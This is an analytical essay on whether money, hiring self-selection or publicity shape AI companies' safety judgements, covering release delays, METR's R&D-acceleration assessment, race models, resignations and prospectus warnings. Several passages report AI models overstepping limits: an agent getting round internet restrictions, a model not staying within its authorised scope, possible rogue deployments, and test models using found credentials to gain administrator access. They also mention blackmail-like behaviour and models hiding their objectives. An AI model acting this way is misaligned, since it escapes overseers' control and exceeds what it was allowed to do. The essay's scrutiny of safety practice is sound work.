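Amodei answered Calvin with his own list of safety decisions that had been expensive for Anthropic. The company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it offered the models only to selected partners, to help those partners secure their systems. Amodei thinks the delay probably sacrificed a significant part of a several-month lead.

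The true cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic has consistently had more demand than computing power, so it may have sold nearly as much computing as it would have without the delay, but at lower prices. The delay also gave competitors time to catch up and gave customers who wanted the best model a reason to look elsewhere. Even if it cost less than Amodei believes, a company that always put revenue first would not have delayed.

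Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also work against its commercial interest. Amodei writes that missing very few dangerous requests means flagging many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise that their models are more permissive. An assessor biased towards sales would instead let more of the dangerous requests through to avoid annoying paying customers.

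Both companies interrupted training in 2026. Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models after one of its agents got round restrictions on internet access.

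OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2, by early December, so it lost only some weeks of sales. But it shelved Astra while trying to raise money from investors, and this is a clear case of a company stopping a profitable launch because of internal test results.

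These decisions show that companies do not always put commercial interest first, but are weaker evidence of how often they do. Several came after incidents that had already attracted official attention, when carrying on could have cost the companies more than stopping. Companies also have good reason to publicise the money they gave up, while the public may never learn that a neutral assessor would have delayed a release.

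### Anthropic's pace according to METR

The best comparison between a company's verdict and an outsider's is about how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR studied this from mid-August to late October 2026, with access to internal data and staff interviews, and published the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

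METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's best guess as about 80% and its range for the overall speed-up as 1.3 to 3.

| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, public report | Not yet twice as fast |
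| 14 August | Anthropic, private report | Just below twice as fast, possibly above |
| September | Anthropic | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| 5 November | METR | About twice as fast in October |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Threshold not met by its newest released model, but uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, to the US securities regulator | Threshold met, based on expected models |

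Anthropic in September and METR in November did not assess quite the same thing, although their conclusions appear to contradict each other directly. METR's estimate runs to October and includes three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic's September document for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is compatible with 2. He also notes that the acceleration is hard to see in the public models alone.

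The word "attributable" also matters. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.8 times the old rate. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not doubled the pace, and METR that the pace had doubled mainly because of AI. Anthropic's threshold is closer to METR's version. It requires a doubling, observed or expected, but it need only be "plausible" that automated research accounts for a substantial part of it. The company could therefore have crossed the threshold even if AI has not caused a sustained doubling.

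In other ways, the threshold is harder to meet than METR's comparison. Progress must be twice as fast as it was during the fastest period, spanning at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. METR compared recent progress with the rate before October 2025. If progress in an earlier period had run at 1.2 times that rate, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6 when measured against that period. The threshold also applies to AI's capabilities as a whole, while METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a correct answer.

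Speeding up researchers is not the same as speeding up progress. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple, for a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. If computing power only tripled in that year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth.

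Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates from METR's result that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing for experiments contribute equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so that speed-up would take four to nine times as much labour. She settles on roughly ten times because new ideas get harder to find. A company could therefore report that its staff worked three times as fast, which sounds dramatic, and still be far below its threshold.

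Employees using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they were without AI. Cotra notes that this figure fits her estimate well, but it came from interviews and informal polls, and METR had warned in May that such self-reports are unreliable. She works at METR, though she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

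METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but disagreed about the early-warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. In March, METR (2026) had found that another Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, generally presented its evidence clearly. In both disputes over automated research, however, METR thought that Anthropic had been too reassuring.

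METR could be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez describes, points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark scores were just the part of METR's analysis that Anthropic had left unredacted, and were not METR's main reason. Some METR staff also disagreed among themselves. But METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they expected to find.

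The public can't settle the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were "commercially sensitive" and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger. The second reason is serious, but both are reasons to withhold the same material, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Anthropic would have published without competitors.

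METR is better placed than Anthropic to judge the evidence impartially, but it isn't entirely independent. Although it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, it says that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and computing credits for its work. A company that disliked its conclusions could offer less access next time. METR still published an unwelcome finding and disclosed that Anthropic had redacted the evidence, which suggests that this pressure did not determine its conclusions.

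Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told the regulator that it had crossed the threshold, and its commercial interest may have favoured this alarming finding. Its policy then calls for expensive security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development and an outside review. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that AI which builds better AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Investors could therefore see crossing the threshold as a sign that the plan was working.

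Outsiders have less evidence against which to check other companies' safety assessments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. This conclusion is about the industry as a whole, so it doesn't show which companies assessed their own models well.

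### Whether shares or competition explain these decisions

Most of the pressures described here would remain even if nobody at an AI company owned shares. A chief executive paid only a salary would still see rivals release models every few months, have the same chip bills to pay, and worry about losing staff and customers.

Economists and political scientists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn have modelled competition between AI companies in a working paper, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In their model, companies race to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. The first to succeed wins a very large prize, while a catastrophe harms everyone. As more companies join, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed,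 so the technology arrives sooner and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

The model also implies that companies may keep racing when the technology's expected value has become negative. An invented example with two companies shows why. Each company has an even chance of winning, the winner gains 10, and each loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 12% if both race, 10% if only one does, and zero if neither does.

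If both race, each can expect 0.88 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.12 × 100, or −7.6. A company that drops out alone can expect −10, because its rival may still cause a catastrophe. Both would do better by stopping together, since each would then get zero, but neither gains by stopping alone. The model could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, even if their warnings are sincere. It could also explain why they ask for rules that would bind the whole industry.

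A leader with no shares could still value the prize at 10 because of fame, scientific achievement or the belief that the world will be safer if a careful company wins. In this example, racing is better than dropping out as long as the prize is worth more than about 4.5. If shares account for 4 of a leader's 10, the same leader without them would value the prize at 6 and still race. If shares account for 6, the leader without them would value it at 4 and drop out.

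Comparing the two companies suggests that competition matters a good deal. In 2025 OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had no direct equity, allowed itself to respond to rivals' releases. In 2026 Anthropic, whose founders soon held nearly $20 billion each, dropped its unconditional commitment. The leaders' personal stakes differed, but the companies made similar decisions and both justified them by what rivals might do. However, two companies are a very small sample, and Altman works with people, such as Brockman, who own a great deal of OpenAI.

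The race model also gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's decision that doesn't involve anyone's shares. In the model, if a company credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors respond by slowing down too. An unconditional promise to pause could have had this effect. Anthropic could answer that its rivals had shown no sign of following, and that a promise works only if rivals believe it and aren't so far behind that they see a pause as a chance to take the lead. The model simplifies how companies respond, and the working paper can't show whether the model or Anthropic's answer fits the real industry.

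None of these cases shows what the same people would have decided without a financial stake. If Amodei had had no financial stake, he might have released Mythos on the same day, released it later, or released it earlier because he had less to lose from a disaster. OpenAI's leaders might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in any case. Private messages could show that someone thought about money, but not that they would have decided differently otherwise.

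## Whether self-selection or publicity explains developers' views of risk

Self-selection could lead AI developers to judge risk differently from outsiders, even if money had never changed anyone's mind. People who think the danger is manageable may be more likely to join an AI company, while worried people may stay away or leave. Some critics think much of what developers say about risk is publicity, which would make it poor evidence of what they believe.

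### How hiring can produce optimistic staff

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on an online forum, begins with an invented company that can race ahead or go slowly. Racing has a 10% chance of destroying the world and no other effect. Going slowly will certainly cost the company 20% of its market share. A company that cares only about money treats the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, so it prefers a 10% chance of losing everything to a certain loss of 20%.

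All of a company's employees might object to racing to develop AI if they knew the true risk, but they can only guess at it, and their guesses vary. If the company hires only people whose guesses are low enough to make racing look acceptable, its whole staff will sincerely support the wrong decision.

Suppose the true risk is 10%, and qualified candidates fall into five equal groups that estimate it at 1%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 19%. The average of their estimates is correct. If only those who say 5% or less take the job, the average among staff is 3%, although nobody has changed their estimate. Self-selection causes a large error only when people disagree widely. If the estimates ran from 8% to 12%, even the most optimistic employees would be close to the truth. Self-selection therefore probably distorts judgements about vague dangers, such as AI that automates AI research, more than judgements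 about dangers that testers can measure.

Selective hiring can happen without anyone planning it. Interviewers may favour optimists while believing they are looking for people who fit the company's culture, and optimists may apply more often. The essay presents selective hiring as a possible mechanism but does not measure its effect at real companies.

An OpenAI employee who commented on the essay thought selective hiring was "very real". In this employee's experience, many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and those who care a lot often leave because of the stress. The employee guessed that the vast majority of colleagues do not take extinction risk seriously, and doubted that the company fires people for worrying about it. These are one person's impressions of a company that had roughly doubled in size every year.

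The same comments also describe pressures that could change people's minds after they join. OpenAI gives promotions and resources to people whose work is obviously useful to the company. Safety researchers get more support if their work makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current product. Someone who spends years on such problems may come to see them as the main ones, whether or not they own shares.

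Anthropic drew its first staff from a very different group. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

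Anthropic may instead attract people who believe that the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders. People who reject that idea have little reason to work there beyond the money or an interest in the research. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his resignation posts, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* carries in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risks. He thought that Anthropic's staff understood them but believed they had to build the technology because nobody else would act responsibly.

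Another commenter on the essay thought this reasoning might be sound, but worried that employees at so many companies applied it to their own employer. If the staff of four companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least three of the four are wrong. Thinking one's own company is the most careful can matter more to a release decision than an estimate of the danger, since even someone who fears extinction may favour a release if they expect a rival to do worse.

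### How to tell selection from influence

AI experts who work in industry seem to trust AI companies more than those at universities do. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024. Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. However, Pew asked about trust in companies, not the chance of a disaster. And because it questioned each expert only once, its survey can't show whether more trusting people go into industry or industry jobs make people more trusting.

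A better study would follow the same people. Researchers would ask candidates for their estimates before they joined a company, shortly before their equity vested, and again after they had left and sold their shares. If outsiders put a risk at 10% on average and staff put it at 3%, the possible causes would leave different records:

| Cause of the gap | Before joining | Before vesting | After leaving and selling |
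|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Financial stake | 10% | 3% | Closer to 10%, if the effect fades |
| Better information inside the company | 10% | 3% | 3% |

The last row matters because employees see evidence that outsiders don't, and some of it may justify less worry. If the effect of a financial stake on employees' risk estimates never faded, the record would look the same as if they had better information. To tell the two apart, researchers could compare employees who see the same evidence but own very different amounts of stock. For example, two engineers who joined Anthropic a year apart may do the same work, while the one who joined first holds shares worth many times more. That engineer may also have joined with stronger views about safety, so the study would have to compare changes in each person's estimate instead of the estimates themselves.

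Such a study is feasible. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 2 points. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees. Staff would have to trust that their employer could not see their answers, and researchers would have to keep in touch with people who left, since they may be the ones who grew more worried.

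Whether changing how assessors are paid would help depends on which explanation is right. If the stake changes people's minds, paying assessors in cash should help. If optimists are the ones who apply, the assessors would still be optimistic however the company paid them. In either case, the public has reason to discount their reassurance.

### What people gave up when they left

Former employees who criticise an AI company provide some evidence of what its staff believe, especially if speaking out costs them money. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements made such criticism very expensive. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise in writing never to criticise the company. If they refused to sign, or later broke the promise, they could lose equity that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed.

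Outsiders who heard few complaints could not tell whether former employees were content or were staying quiet to protect their equity. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so embarrassed him. OpenAI then dropped the clause and released former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. The *New York Times* reported that June that he had been prepared to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, though OpenAI eventually let him keep them. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. His case is good evidence that a large financial stake does not change everyone's judgement. It is weak evidence of how often a stake does, because employees whose shares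 had made them less worried would have had no reason to leave in protest.

Coxon gave up equity that had not yet vested. He had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He told her that he no longer stood to gain from Anthropic's valuation. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested.

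A person who was only pretending to be worried would be unlikely to give up money to do it, so Coxon's financial sacrifice makes his warning more likely to be sincere, but not more likely to be right. Suppose that 0.1% of employees would resign in alarm in a given year if the danger were small, and 0.3% if it were large. A company with 5,300 employees would then lose about 5 people in the first case and 16 in the second. At least one resignation would be almost certain in both cases, so a single resignation is very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is, even if the person gave up a fortune. An outsider could learn more from how many people leave and from the specific facts they report.

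Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, and he did not report that it had got a safety judgement wrong. But he expected the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. He also thought an exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped his colleagues justify pressing on. That observation, from someone who had worked among Anthropic's staff, bears on the belief they seem to share.

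Two months later, at an event at Stanford University, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon whether the OpenAI shares he still owned undermined his credibility. "I like money, bro," Coxon answered, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, and he agreed that it was "blood money". By 19 November he had pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

Coxon's shares gave more reason to doubt his consistency than to doubt his warning. The slowdown he called for would probably have made them less valuable, so he was arguing against his own financial interest. They would have given him a motive to mislead if he had criticised only Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, but he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. However, attention can also be a reward for resigning publicly, and his post drew more than 115 million views within two days.

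Coxon was less certain about leaving than about the danger. He said at Stanford that he might have had more impact by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, had responded to the resignation by writing that Coxon was right about the risk. Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best, but had no plan yet for keeping control of AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on track to have one. The two seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a worried person should keep working at Anthropic, so a survey of their risk estimates alone would have shown little difference between them.

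### Whether warnings are advertising

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who helped to found the AI research group Google Brain, has accused some AI companies of profiting from fear of the technology. He told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In a talk to start-up founders in 2025, he said that the idea of AI accidentally wiping out humanity had made certain businesses look more powerful and helped them to raise money.

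Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in November 2025, just after Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. LeCun replied on social media that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were frightening the public with dubious studies. Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. LeCun thought they aimed to get open-source models regulated out of existence.

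Rules can favour large companies. A safety law that cost every developer $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earned $50 billion and 20% from one that earned $100 million. But the critics have interests too. Meta released many of its models for anyone to download while LeCun worked there, and Ng invests in start-ups that build on other companies' models. Their shareholdings don't show that either man is wrong.

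Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, answered Ng in 2023 that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Many people with no model to sell are also worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, many of them academics. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Companies may have helped spread this fear, but it would be hard to explain it as a sales campaign.

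If the warnings were mainly publicity, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. But Coxon wrote, in posts reported by Yeniçağ, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, while admitting their fears in private. He is only one witness, but Anthropic's private estimate of how far AI had sped up its research was also more alarming than the version it published in August.

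Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that some of the least sensible voices dominated earlier discussion of AI risk. He thinks they made a backlash inevitable by using language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without enough evidence. He writes that by 2025 and 2026, AI's opportunities, rather than its risks, were driving many political decisions. For a company that had spread fear to get strict laws, this would have been a failure.

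Anthropic's requests to lawmakers fit only part of the charge. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on a forum for effective altruists, relays critics' claims that the company opposed independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. A bill that Anthropic drafted leaked in 2026. In thezvi, Mowshowitz judged it stronger in some ways than a rival proposal and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

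If these accounts are fair, Anthropic was not using fear to get the strictest rules it could, and may have wanted milder national rules in place of stricter local ones, which would also suit a large company. Commercial interest therefore seems to explain the details of Anthropic's lobbying better than it explains why the company talks about catastrophe.

In *anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people this is not okay*, Newport attributes developers' warnings about AI risk to an ideology of salvation through technology that has influenced Altman, Amodei and many of their employees. Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that systems built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. If he is right, the developers are sincere but mistaken, and their error need not have come from owning shares or seeking publicity. Self-selection could still have gathered people with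 the same ideology in the same few companies.

A sincere warning can also be good for business. The website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk did Anthropic very little harm for five years and set it apart from its competitors. It also helped recruitment, since Coxon had joined because of the company's reputation for safety. Anthropic's leaders could have sincerely believed their warnings and still have talked about the danger more often because it attracted customers and staff.

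### The industry's future and the company's own product

A company can gain from a warning about where AI is heading and lose from a warning about the model it sells today. The direction of its commercial interest depends on the subject:

| Subject | Commercial reason to exaggerate the danger | Commercial reason to play it down |
|---|---|---|
| AI in ten years' time | Makes the technology seem powerful and attracts worried recruits | Avoids strict laws |
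| What a current model can do | Impresses customers and investors | Avoids expensive safeguards |
| Whether a current model's safeguards suffice | Almost none | Allows the release to go ahead |
| An accident that has already happened | Almost none | Avoids lawsuits and lost customers |

Readers therefore can't use Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% to judge Anthropic's reports on its own models. Even if the estimate is salesmanship, that is no reason to expect the reports to be too gloomy, and even if he is being frank about the future, his company may be less frank about its current product.

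Anthropic's prospectus warned investors that AI could threaten humanity and disclosed that four of the company's models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

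A developer protecting its commercial interests would express this combination of alarm about the future and reassurance about the present, but so would an honest developer whose current models were fairly safe. METR, which had no shares to protect, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. The two kinds of developer would behave differently only if their current model were dangerous. The honest one would then warn people about its own product, as OpenAI to some extent did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

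### The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus

Investors may sue a company for leaving a risk out of its prospectus, but companies seldom get into trouble for listing too many. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a long, wide-ranging list of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Anthropic's list is still exceptionally long, at 69,800 words compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills. The company warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with harmful goals could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. Anthropic may also find it harder to measure how safe its models are as they get better at concealing their objectives, according to passages that Nolan quotes.

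These warnings reveal little about how likely Anthropic thinks a disaster is. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company wrote that advanced AI "could pose" existential risks if developers did not build and deploy it responsibly. That would be true whether the chance were one in a million or the 10% to 25% that Anthropic's chief executive has given. The wording about current models is equally unclear. Mills understood it to mean that existing models, including Anthropic's own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* presented the warning as applying only to advanced future systems.

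Mowshowitz reviewed the prospectus for thezvi and concluded that it plays the danger down "quite a lot". He complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as a routine one. The passages that IBTimes UK quotes do use the passive voice. Anthropic wrote that concerns about catastrophe have been raised within the company and by researchers, regulators and others, without saying whether its leaders share them. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it had understated its willingness to pay for safety.

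That last point counts against the idea that Anthropic always uses safety as advertising. Customers and recruits may like a company that gives up revenue to be careful, but investors may not. The company seems to have adjusted its tone to suit its audience, which is a reason to compare what it tells different groups before taking any one statement as its real view.

The State of AI considers the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus more telling than its earlier ones, because the company is legally liable for what the prospectus says. Liability gives managers some reason to be accurate, but it mainly encourages them to leave nothing out. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence that the company is worried. A reassuring statement is more credible there than in an advertisement, since investors could sue if it proved false. This makes Anthropic's statement about its models' break-ins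 somewhat more credible, but the company claimed only that it had found no evidence of other goals, which would be true even if it had not looked very hard.

Securities law also exists to protect investors, so a company can meet its duty to them without estimating how much harm it might do to the public.

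## Whether the motives behind productive work also produce corrupt conduct

AI companies may select people for ambition as well as optimism about risk. Building a leading model takes years of hard work and billions of dollars, and people who strongly desire wealth or power may be the most willing to attempt it. If the same desire makes people more willing to cheat, the industry could be unintentionally entrusting its safety judgements to unusually corruptible people.

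The argument is that exceptional output requires an unusually strong desire for money, status or power, and that this desire also makes improper gain more tempting. If so, a field that promotes people for their output will tend to promote people who are more prone to corruption, the use of an entrusted position for private gain. The conclusion holds only if successful people have nothing that offsets the temptation, such as greater self-control or a reputation they are afraid to lose.

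### Claims about the character of AI leaders

*Corporate leaders might be greedy, hubristic, and/or reckless*, a comment on an online forum, makes a blunt version of this argument. The commenter thinks it more than 99% likely that corporate leaders have these traits or will have them, because the upper levels of business generally reward them. Once someone is wealthy enough, even a failed reckless bet rarely ends their career. The commenter also estimates that it would take at least $10 billion to $100 billion to have a reasonable chance of creating artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). On this view, only someone "exceedingly greedy, hubristic and/or reckless" is likely to get control of that much money.

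But controlling money is different from wanting to own it. Altman directs spending on that scale and holds no direct equity in OpenAI. Investors may also choose leaders for their technical skill or reputation for honesty, since few people want to hand $10 billion to someone who might misuse it. The commenter could reply that some leaders want power instead of money, but 99% would still be a guess.

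*Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by dark personalities*, an article from the Swiss business school IMD, raises a related worry. It appeared after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Altman, and it points out that the board members who fired him had no financial stake in the company's success. Its author was particularly concerned by an account in *The New Yorker* that Altman was a survivalist, someone who prepares for the collapse of society. Being a survivalist could mean that he takes catastrophes seriously, and it is not evidence that he is greedy or corrupt.

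### Mandeville, Hume and Baumol

In *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), the physician Bernard Mandeville argued that private vices could bring public benefits. He described a rich hive of vain, greedy and dishonest bees whose trade collapses when the god Jove makes them honest. The philosopher David Hume called avarice "the spur of industry" in his essay *Of Civil Liberty*. He also thought commerce tended to decay under absolute monarchs because it was less honourable there, which implies that ambitious people go where a society offers them respect.

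The American economist William Baumol built a theory on that second idea. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to add to their own wealth, power and prestige. An entrepreneur in this sense may invent a product, exploit a legal loophole or organise a criminal gang. Baumol argued that such people are always present, and that the main difference between societies is "the rules of the game", meaning how well each activity is rewarded.

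In ancient Rome, respectable men could get rich from land, moneylending and public office, but industry and trade were considered degrading and fell largely to former slaves. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of his day, made 2.2 million sesterces in legitimate profits from governing Cilicia. He had once said that 600,000 a year was enough for a life of luxury. Roman writers also told of a man who showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, hoping for a reward. Tiberius had him beheaded, supposedly to protect the value of gold. The story may well be untrue, but it fits a society where an inventor would look to a ruler, not investors, for his reward.

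Cicero's case is especially relevant to AI companies because he broke no rules. An executive who owns shares in an AI developer and approves the release of its model may also become richer without breaking any.

Baumol admitted that his historical examples "hardly 'prove'" the theory. Rome differed from later societies in many other ways, and he chose the cases himself. He also accepted that new rules can change who becomes an entrepreneur, as well as what existing entrepreneurs do. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of the rules from those of the character of the people at the top.

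### Whether greed makes people more productive

Psychologists have tested parts of the argument by measuring greed. *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans) defines greed as the insatiable desire for more. The most common questionnaire, from *Dispositional greed* (Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues, 2015), asks people to rate their agreement with seven statements, such as "I always want more", on a scale from 1 to 5.

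Greedy people may well work harder. *Greedy people might be frowned upon, but are they the winners?*, a Psyche essay by a researcher in the field, mentions evidence that they are more driven to make progress and accomplish things. Hoyer, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *Greed*, describe a study in which greedier people gave up leisure to keep working, even when they could not consume what they earned.

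The extra effort does not reliably bring in more money. Hoyer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 2,367 people from a representative panel of the Dutch population. Greed had almost no correlation with personal income (−0.01) and a very weak one with household income (0.07). Greed and household income shared only about 0.5% of their variation. When Hoyer and colleagues write in their summary that greedy people had "higher economic outcomes", they are referring to household income, which includes a partner's earnings.

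Greed may pay better in some jobs than in others. Hoyer and colleagues cite a survey of about 120,000 Dutch employees in which greedier sales managers earned substantially more than their colleagues. In their own data, greed was also slightly positively linked with personal income among people who were working. However, greed may do harm at the top of companies. Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Greedy bastards*, cite research that found shareholders earned lower returns when chief executives were greedier.

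Plain selfishness seems to help even less. On one of the two measures Hoyer and colleagues used, people who gave less weight to others' interests had slightly lower household incomes. This may be because people give positions of status to colleagues who cooperate well. Adam Smith, famous for praising self-interest, thought avarice was "short-sighted" and could damage a businessman's own wealth.

These studies provide little evidence about the founders of AI companies. A representative sample of Dutch adults contains very few people with exceptional careers, and income is a poor measure of achievement. An appetite that doesn't affect most people's pay could still matter in a field where only a handful of people can succeed.

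Curiosity, pride in doing a job well and a sense of duty can also drive exceptional work. Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from people who worried about AI's dangers. *Defining greed*, by Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues, asked Dutch and American participants which features were most central to greed. They considered never being satisfied central and ambition peripheral.

Counting curiosity and duty as strong desires too could make the first premise defensible, but it would leave the second unsupported, because research on greed does not show that people who badly want to solve a hard problem are more willing to take bribes. Curiosity could still distort a safety judgement, for example if a researcher is impatient to see what a model can do. That would be a bias rather than corruption, and changing the researcher's pay would not remove it.

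### Whether greedier people behave worse

The evidence for the second premise is better. Seuntjens and colleagues surveyed 3,413 adults in the United States, Belgium and the Netherlands. One group reported how often they had done things like cheat in an exam, evade a fare or run a red light. The others rated how acceptable or justifiable various misdeeds were. Greedier people admitted to more misconduct or judged it more leniently, with an average correlation of 0.28.

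A correlation of that size is of little use for judging any one person. If both traits followed a bell curve, 59% of the greedier half of the population would also be in the half more inclined to misconduct, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. Even if Brockman's private journal entry about reaching a billion dollars showed that he was greedy, it would be weak evidence that he was dishonest.

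Age also accounts for part of the correlation, since younger people were both greedier and more lenient. The survey question closest to corruption asked 269 Dutch adults whether accepting a bribe in the course of one's duties could be justified. Greed correlated with leniency at 0.30, but this fell to 0.14 after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Seuntjens and colleagues also ran a bribery game with 172 students. Each student imagined that a student association had dropped €200 down a drain and asked them to choose one of ten plumbers to recover it. The cheapest plumber charged the association €20 and offered the student nothing. The most expensive charged the whole €200 and offered the student a bribe of €144. The researchers picked one student at random and carried out that student's choice with real money.

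Of the students, 78.5% took a bribe, and greedier students took larger ones. Each extra point on the greed scale doubled the odds of taking a bribe. The paper describes this as a doubling of the probability, but a probability of 78.5% cannot double. Doubling the odds would raise it to about 88%. The offer therefore tempted most students, whether or not they were especially greedy.

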